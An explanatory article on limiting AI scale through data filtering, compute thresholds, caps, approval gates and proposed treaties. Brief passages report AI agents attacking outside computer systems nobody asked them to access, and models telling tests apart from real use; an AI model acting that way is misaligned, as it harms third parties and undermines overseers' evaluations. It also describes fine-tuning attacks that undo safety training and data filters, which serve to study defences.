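# Limits on the scale of AI systems: training data, compute, deployment and approval gates

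## What can be limited, and at which stage

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have become more capable largely because developers trained them on more data, used more computing power, and gave them more parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training. A limit on scale deliberately caps one of these quantities, or it restricts how many people may use the finished system or what the system may do without a person's approval. Some limits are laws, some are a company's own rules, and many are only proposals.

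People have argued about slowing AI since at least 2023, but the argument became pressing in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up work on their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act over many steps with little supervision) had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to access.

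### From raw data to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of building a new language model into stages, and limits can apply at each stage.

The developer first collects text, code and images, mostly from the internet, then removes duplicates and unwanted material. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) equates four tokens with about three English words, and puts the training data of GPT-2 (2019) at 4 billion tokens and that of GPT-4 (2023) at almost 13 trillion. A limit at this stage can apply to the amount of data or to its content. A developer might leave out papers on dangerous pathogens in the hope that the model never learns the subject.

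Pretraining comes next, and is the first and largest round of training. The model starts as a huge collection of numbers called parameters, which Our World in Data likens to knobs. The model predicts the next token of the text, and after each batch of predictions the training software turns the knobs slightly to make the right token more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a "base model". The unit of computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computing and FLOP per second measures its speed, but people often confuse the two. For example, one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). A rule about a training run needs the total, whereas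 a rule about a data centre would more naturally use the speed. Most proposals to limit computing apply to pretraining. A rule could also require approval before the run starts, or stop the run once the model predicts text better than an agreed level.

A base model is good at continuing a text and not much else. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute of pretraining, but they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A ceiling that counts only pretraining would miss that gain. The 1% figure is from 2024 and is probably too low now, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements come increasingly from post-training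 and from extra computing when a model is used. Developers already alternate between post-training and testing, so a rule that halts work when a test finds a dangerous ability would fit easily at this stage.

Next, engineers connect the model to other software, such as filters, web access, and tools that let it plan and act. The company's staff can use the system before any customer sees it, and outsiders know very little about this internal use. Possible limits at this stage include a waiting period before the model may help with AI research and a restriction on which of the company's systems it can change.

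How much a company can limit a model after public release depends on how it releases the model. If the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, it can restrict users, countries, tasks or volume, and tighten those restrictions at any time. If it publishes the parameters for anyone to download (an "open-weight" release), it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. The company can therefore reliably limit an open-weight model only before releasing it.

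Running a trained model to get answers or actions is called inference. It also uses FLOP, and it uses more when the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. After release, an operator can limit the number of copies, the time an agent may work alone, or the actions it may take without a check. The developer also keeps updating the system, often with more fine-tuning, so the version in use may no longer be the one that passed the tests.

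### The arithmetic of a training run

A short formula gives a close estimate of the compute that a training run needs:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about 4 more.

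The formula closely matches published figures. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the figure listed by the research organisation Epoch AI. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only a fraction of the parameters is used for any given token, and N should count only that active fraction. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of roughly 18.

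For a fixed C, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Earlier work had advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. To check their finding, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model four times its size. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks.

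Chinchilla's figures give 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb. Substituting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², so a hundredfold increase in compute is enough to train a model ten times larger on ten times the data.

This finding poorly describes what developers do now. Later scrutiny of the statistics moved the best ratio slightly, to nearer 25 tokens per parameter, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recounts. Developers deliberately go much further, because the rule gives the best model for a given training budget but ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. A company with many millions of users would rather train a small model for far longer and save on every answer. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Latent Feedback Is a Compute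 and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) checked 257 base models and found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion.

Training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Chinchilla about 5.9 × 10^23, even though Llama 3 8B has only about a ninth as many parameters. A cap on parameters alone would push developers towards small models with very long training, while a cap on tokens alone would push them towards larger models trained on less data. Developers could not get around a compute limit by trading parameters for tokens, because compute depends on the product of the two.

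### Threshold, cap, gate and pause

Public debate uses the word "limit" for at least four instruments, and an objection to one of them often misses the others.

A threshold is a level at which duties begin, and crossing it is legal. For example, a small business whose sales pass a certain figure has to register for sales tax, but it may keep growing as long as it files the paperwork. Heim and Koessler want training-compute thresholds to work this way, as a first filter that regulators use to identify which models deserve testing, and they think the existing legal thresholds mostly do.

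A cap is a level that nobody may exceed. In a podcast episode on ways to slow AI, the career advice group 80,000 Hours describes one that would limit the computing power a company may use to train a single model. Governments would raise this cap slowly.

An approval gate stops work at a fixed point until checks succeed or someone with authority agrees, whatever the system's size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two gates for the most advanced models. A regulator would eventually approve each training run before it starts, then use independent tests to decide whether the model can be released.

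A pause stops something already under way, either for a set time or until a condition is met. In 2026, for example, OpenAI held up its biggest training run for some weeks to tighten security.

Real proposals combine these. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that all developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, which combines a cap with a gate. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not specify the level of the cap or when it would take effect. Until someone does, it is hard to know how much the cap would restrain anybody. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm it. He insists that this "pacing" does not mean halting training, so his proposal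 is closer to a gate than to a pause.

### The case for limiting scale

Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. Researchers have measured scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls as compute rises, and lower error usually goes with better performance on practical tasks. Many of those tasks are both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more damage.

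The general trend is easier to forecast than any particular ability. Our World in Data gives the example of three-digit addition, which early language models failed at but models above a certain size handled easily. Some researchers think such jumps are partly an artefact of marking, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides steady progress towards one. They may well be right, but a developer who has only that kind of test still gets little warning of a new ability. Testing the finished model may not settle what it can do either, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

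Measurable inputs such as compute appeal to regulators because they can be assessed earlier than a model's abilities. Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these after training, or even after release, and by then someone could have stolen the model. A company has to plan the number of parameters and the amount of training data before it starts, so it can estimate compute in advance. A frontier run also needs buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide, and its cost keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, on what they call optimistic assumptions.

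These limits help only if someone makes good use of the delay. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He calls current models a "gold mine" for that research and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The case for delay is weaker for anyone who doubts that safety research would advance much in two years.

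### The case against

The most obvious drawback of limiting new models is losing the benefits they would have brought. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, people will die because of the delay. 80,000 Hours replies that a limit on new models leaves the existing ones available to everyone, and that nobody has come close to exhausting their uses. That seems true, but it answers only part of the objection, since any cure that needs a stronger model would still be delayed.

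Competition is the harder problem, because a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to those that do not, even if all of them would prefer to move more slowly. 80,000 Hours adds that a company pausing for a month today loses about a month of its lead, but might lose several months against a competitor whose AI does all its research. Between countries, the worry is that restraint by democracies would let authoritarian governments take the lead in the technology. These are good reasons to doubt that one company can limit itself for long, but they are much weaker objections to a limit that binds everyone, provided that somebody can check compliance.

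Critics also object that scale is a poor measure of harm. Heim and Koessler note that compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is loose. GPT-5 is evidence against relying on the first two correlations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. OpenAI had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a system's risks now also come from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it, and that any criterion based on training compute may soon be out of date. It favors regulating the large companies that build these systems over regulating the models.

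Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "crude proxy" but still defend it as a first filter. With the same methods, a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule gets a weaker model, and methods improve gradually enough for regulators to adjust. This is a decent defence of a threshold, where a mistake means some unnecessary testing of a harmless model. It is a much weaker defence of a cap, which would block that harmless model outright and allow a dangerous one trained with little compute.

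## Limits on training data

Existing limits on training data rarely cap the number of tokens. Most restrict what the data contains, mainly to keep models from learning about biological weapons and to protect personal data.

### Why token caps are rare

The finite supply of human writing does not set a firm cap on training tokens, because a developer that runs short of new text can repeat what it has, buy more, or have a model write some. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

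Repetition is the cheapest of these. An epoch is one pass through a dataset, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared models that had the same total number of training tokens but different amounts of unique text. A few epochs made a negligible difference to prediction error, and repetition kept bringing useful gains up to about 16 epochs. A formula describes the decline:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

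Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15 that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. D_eff is the amount of fresh text that would train the model as well as the repeated text does. With one trillion unique tokens, four epochs are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh tokens and 16 epochs about 10.5 trillion. The limit is 16 trillion, however many passes are added. The formula overestimates the value of very large numbers of passes, because some models trained for 44 epochs got worse midway through training.

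A cap on unique text would leave a developer a lot of room to scale up training, because the developer could train on the same text repeatedly. A limit on compute would restrict that repetition. In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, every pass over the text adds to D as if the text were new.

The usual estimate is that repeating data for up to four epochs works nearly as well as using new data, but that number isn't constant. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that for linear regression, a simple statistical model, the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset, and supports this with tests on language models. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuning runs of equal compute on long worked examples of reasoning.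 It found that several passes over a small set could beat training on a larger one, so a token cap at that stage would restrain very little.

Text written by models further loosens the limit on training data, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model trains mainly on the output of the one before, quality falls and rare material disappears first, an effect called "model collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the collapse did not happen when they kept the original human text and added the generated text to it. Developers can also check generated answers in mathematics and programming and throw away the wrong ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own models, to teach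 several smaller models to reason.

A regulator would also struggle to count tokens. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because they fear copyright claims.

### How a content filter works

Developers filter training data to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject. The usual alternative is to train the model to refuse questions about the subject, which leaves the knowledge in the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can often undo that refusal training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

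The most detailed public test of filtering comes from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) targeted a proxy in *Deep Ignorance*. They chose virology and laboratory techniques that are close to bioweapons work but fairly harmless by themselves. WMDP-Bio, an existing multiple-choice quiz, tests this knowledge.

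The next step was a keyword filter that took little compute. A language model extracted characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on the target subject. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post reports a list of about 6,000 terms and a training collection of over 400 million documents. Software let through any document with fewer than two of these terms, so word searches alone cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.

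Word lists can flag harmless documents, such as a news story about a hospital that mentions two pathogens. The pipeline can therefore send flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on labelled examples. The classifier scores each document, and the software removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier processed only flagged documents, it used about 0.83% as much compute as the training run.

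The team tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. The weak filter treated the pretraining documents the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, which reduced removals there to 4.96%. The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion tokens each. They repeated a little text in the filtered training runs to reach that total.

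A model could score 46% on WMDP-Bio just by picking the longest answer, when chance is 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote a harder version that never shows the choices side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version and showed no apparent loss on general tests outside biology.

Filtering had a more modest effect in an Anthropic experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to find material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch with and without it. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it measures accuracy above chance (25%), which fell from 8.7 points to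 5.8. Tests of harmless knowledge showed no significant drop. The unfiltered model scored only slightly above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about strong models. Anthropic did not publish the model's size or the share of data removed.

In the experiment, the classifier that scored best on artificial test documents failed when the team added it to the filter as a second check. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team suspected that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Developers probably have to train a model to find out whether a filter works.

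### Undoing the filter

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the subject they had filtered out of the training data. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also failed to restore the filtered knowledge, though it quickly broke the safeguards added after pretraining.

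This is a small obstacle in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The text costs more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and text on building an actual weapon should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. The filter's protection therefore depends much more on how scarce the removed text is than on the price of computing, and it is weak if the text is still on the web.

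Filtering seems to work better on larger models, which is encouraging because larger models might be better at inferring what was removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tested removing whole documents and removing individual tokens, which can cut a medical passage from a mostly harmless article and keep the rest. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The gap grew with model size for both methods.

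Document filtering did less well in their fine-tuning tests. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the strictest token filtering as to undo a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* reported a tenfold advantage, although the two teams used different models and compared against different safeguards. All of these models are also tiny by current standards, and nobody seems to have published the same test on frontier models.

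A more serious weakness is that a model can use information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking to the filter, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous page, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That argument is weaker for agents that can search, compare and combine many papers on their own.

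### What filtering costs

A filter broad enough to matter may also remove science that people want. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly weakened their models in biology, the field closest to medicine, but not in other sciences. Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering to prevent chemical and biological weapons misuse. A staff member said that removing only weapons-specific text had small effects, and that a stronger filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic has not published those experiments, so it is hard to say how good its filters were. Its task was also much harder than that of *Deep Ignorance*, since it was trying to make a frontier model with web access useless to a weapon-maker, rather than make a small model fail a test.

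OpenAI, by contrast, told users of its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data, Fortune reported. The two choices are compatible because the models are released differently. Filtering removes useful science, and a company that keeps a model on its own computers can instead block dangerous questions as they arrive. Few safeguards other than filtering last once a company has released a model's weights.

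Some researchers want to keep the knowledge in the model and control who can use it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added small modules to a model and steered most of the learning from each sensitive subject into its own module. A company could switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for vetted scientists. In a model of 800 million parameters, switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and one training run replaced five separately filtered models. However, the test attack used only about half a million tokens, and the team expects a larger one to recover part of the knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to discuss dangerous material only after the company's software inserts a hidden marker. This would not protect an open-weight model, because users could insert the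 marker themselves.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the uses of AI safety methods for censorship, raises another objection, that a government could use the same filters to remove a historical event or a viewpoint. This is harder to rule out because companies keep their filters private. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mention filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or whether the filter worked.

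Filtering training data leaves a model's general ability almost untouched. Researchers count this as a success, and it is one for preventing misuse, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to limit how powerful AI becomes. A model that knows no virology can still become very good at programming or persuasion. Filtering also does not reliably change behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text did not consistently make models harder to turn toxic, and they suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents while general tendencies do not. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI might deceive its overseers, but they did not test the idea.

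### Viruses and controlled biological data

Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, and developers usually publish their parameters. The main safeguard is filtering the training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

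Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of filtering training data by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch. Their broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. In one test, they had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

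Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the largest model's scores hardly changed on the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even at 3 billion parameters. That took at most 24 × 10^18 FLOP, under half a percent of the original training compute as estimated by C ≈ 6ND. The team measured how well the models predict viral proteins, not how much they would help someone build a dangerous virus.

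One finding does favour controlling the data itself. When the team removed some viral families from the training data, the models generally got worse at those families and not at others, so models do not seem to infer one family's proteins from another's. Someone who cannot get the sequences would then have trouble restoring the lost ability.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling access to biological data through a system modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each dataset would receive a Biosecurity Data Level from 0 to 4, based on how much it could help a model acquire dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic virus would spread more easily. Higher levels would have tighter access controls. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody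 should post such data anonymously for untraceable download (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). She said developers currently have no expert guidance on which data is risky and have to guess.

The proposal would control future data more effectively than existing data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, and nobody can recall the copies. High-quality biological data is scarce in most other areas, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a US National Academies report, so controls on new experiments could still matter a good deal. Outbreaks are the hard case. In early 2020, scientists needed the coronavirus genome within days, and more people would have died if a committee had taken weeks to approve access. Any such system would need a fast emergency exception, and whether one can work quickly enough has not yet been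 properly tested.

### Personal data and deletion orders

Privacy law also limits training data, for reasons unrelated to how powerful the model is. Under the data minimisation rule in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may use only the personal data necessary for its stated purpose. A developer can still argue that a general-purpose model needs an enormous amount of text. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in Germany largely accepted this argument when it refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It found that Meta had no less intrusive way to reach the same goal as effectively.

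The law has mostly delayed training or removed particular data. Meta paused its training plans in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected, and went ahead about eleven months later with clearer notices and an easier way for users to opt out. In August 2024 the same regulator took X to court over its chatbot Grok. X kept Grok in service but agreed to stop using public posts by European users that it had collected over roughly three months.

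Regulators can order a company to delete a model trained on unlawfully obtained data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this could be a proportionate remedy where erasing the data is not enough. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used it. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent, required the company to delete both the pictures and the resulting models. By then Everalbum had closed the app and, by its own account, released a new model built without those pictures. In 2022 the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

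Deleting the whole model makes technical sense because nobody can reliably remove one set of examples from a finished model. It is also a severe penalty. Everalbum lost an outdated face-recognition system, but the developer of a frontier language model would lose a training run worth many millions of dollars. The threat gives developers a good reason to check where their data came from, but they can still train an equally large model on lawfully obtained data.

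## Limits on training compute

European and American laws already use training compute to decide which developers must test their models or report on them. Several groups of researchers want governments to ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Both kinds of rule depend on how developers count compute, and two honest developers could report quite different totals for the same model.

### Two ways to count

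The approximation C ≈ 6ND works from the model, with six operations for every parameter and every training token. An outsider often knows neither number. The other method works from the chips:

$$C \approx n \times p \times u \times t$$

Here n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, t is the training time in seconds, and u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilisation is usually far below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 12,000 of them would need about three months to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

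The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods. The results can differ because chips may perform operations that the formula leaves out, such as repeating a calculation to save memory or multiplying by zero.

### What belongs in the total

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that a developer should count all the compute it used to develop a system. They worry most about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Training the student model takes little compute, so a developer that leaves out the teacher can report a very small total. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it. Guidelines from the Frontier Model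 Forum, an industry group, would permit this omission.

Text written by models raises a similar problem. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal length to a question, and the developer trains it on only the best one. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes 6. Each token used in training therefore requires 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter, but the formula counts only 6. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, objected that much generated text never reaches the final training data, so the compute used to generate it has no direct connection to the model. This objection is weak because discarding the bad answers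 is a large part of what makes the rest worth training on.

Developers also abandon some training runs and restart others from an earlier copy of the model. Casper and colleagues want to count the compute used in these discarded branches, because otherwise a developer could keep much of its work out of the total. Counting it does little harm under a reporting threshold but would be harsh under a cap, since a developer whose run failed after using half its allowance would have only the other half left to try again.

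They would exempt two kinds of compute from the total. Compute used only to reduce risk, such as by filtering child abuse material out of the data, should not count, or developers would have a reason to do less of this work. The compute behind free, openly available resources should not count either, unless the developer itself released them recently, perhaps within the previous six months. Without that exception, a company could publish a partly trained model and then continue training it without counting the compute already used. For the many unclear cases, they want an itemised report that an auditor can check. They also want a separate threshold for cost, since a developer can reduce compute by paying people to write data.

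When someone modifies another company's model, the regulator has to decide whether the result is a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one third of the original model's training compute. Anyone who uses more than that to modify a model takes on a developer's legal duties for the modification. If the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold is instead one third of the relevant legal threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for the most advanced ones.

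The one-third threshold is very high. Fine-tuning has typically taken about 1% of pretraining compute, so most modifiers could use 30 times as much without taking on any obligations. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less than a third of the compute quickly changed what a model could do. The rule spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but it will not cover some of the modifications that matter.

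### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold for frontier models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning its failures or misuse could cause harm across the European market. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it.

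The threshold can be wrong in both directions, and the law allows for this. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers for not complying, although they have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

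The European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help identify "general-purpose" models, whose developers have lighter duties on documentation and copyright. It also considers what the model does, so a model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather is outside these rules even if its training used 10^24 FLOP.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now use the same figure. California's total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

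None of these laws caps the size of a training run. Llama 3.1-405B is above the European threshold and below the American one, and a developer could lawfully train a model with a hundred times as much compute if it met the duties that apply. Regulators also depend on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify them.

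### Proposed caps

A cap on training compute would make training runs above a set size illegal. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

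Three other proposals include a numerical limit: *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025), and the "Compute Pause Button" described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in all four proposals. The table adds the largest model that each ban would allow if the model were trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

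| Proposal | Approval, licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Largest new model allowed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion parameters | Ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP; no more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion parameters | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion parameters | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19; licence for modifications that add capability |
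| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion parameters | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of a ceiling, and crossing it would lead to closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, classifies this as a ban, which is a loose use of the term.

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand because the proposals have different aims. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would let a licensed company use about 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B, so it would stop growth beyond that point without outlawing models like Llama. MIRI's ceiling is well below the compute used to train some existing models.

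Limits on computing speed can matter more than limits on total compute. A cluster running at 10^19 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, would need almost eight years at 40% utilisation to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Miotti's rules, the speed limit would therefore constrain a single site long before the limit on total compute did. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take under ten months at the same utilisation.

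### Why MIRI chose 10^24

Like Belfield, MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but it proposes limiting training compute instead because developers can estimate compute before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives several reasons for setting the threshold so low.

The main reason for a low limit is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research unaided. Scaling laws do not help much, because they forecast how well a model predicts text and assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It also thinks that existing models may be close to some dangerous abilities, and it wants a margin for the better algorithms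 that researchers will find in the year or two before any treaty takes effect.

The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to keep hobbyists and people doing ordinary computing from breaking the rules by accident. MIRI admits that higher limits would be easier to police, since a run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one on 1,000, but it decided to give this little weight.

These reasons support a cap below the current frontier, but they don't show that it should be 10^24 FLOP rather than 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI calls the figure a best guess and accepts that the world would be gambling that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the algorithms available when the treaty began.

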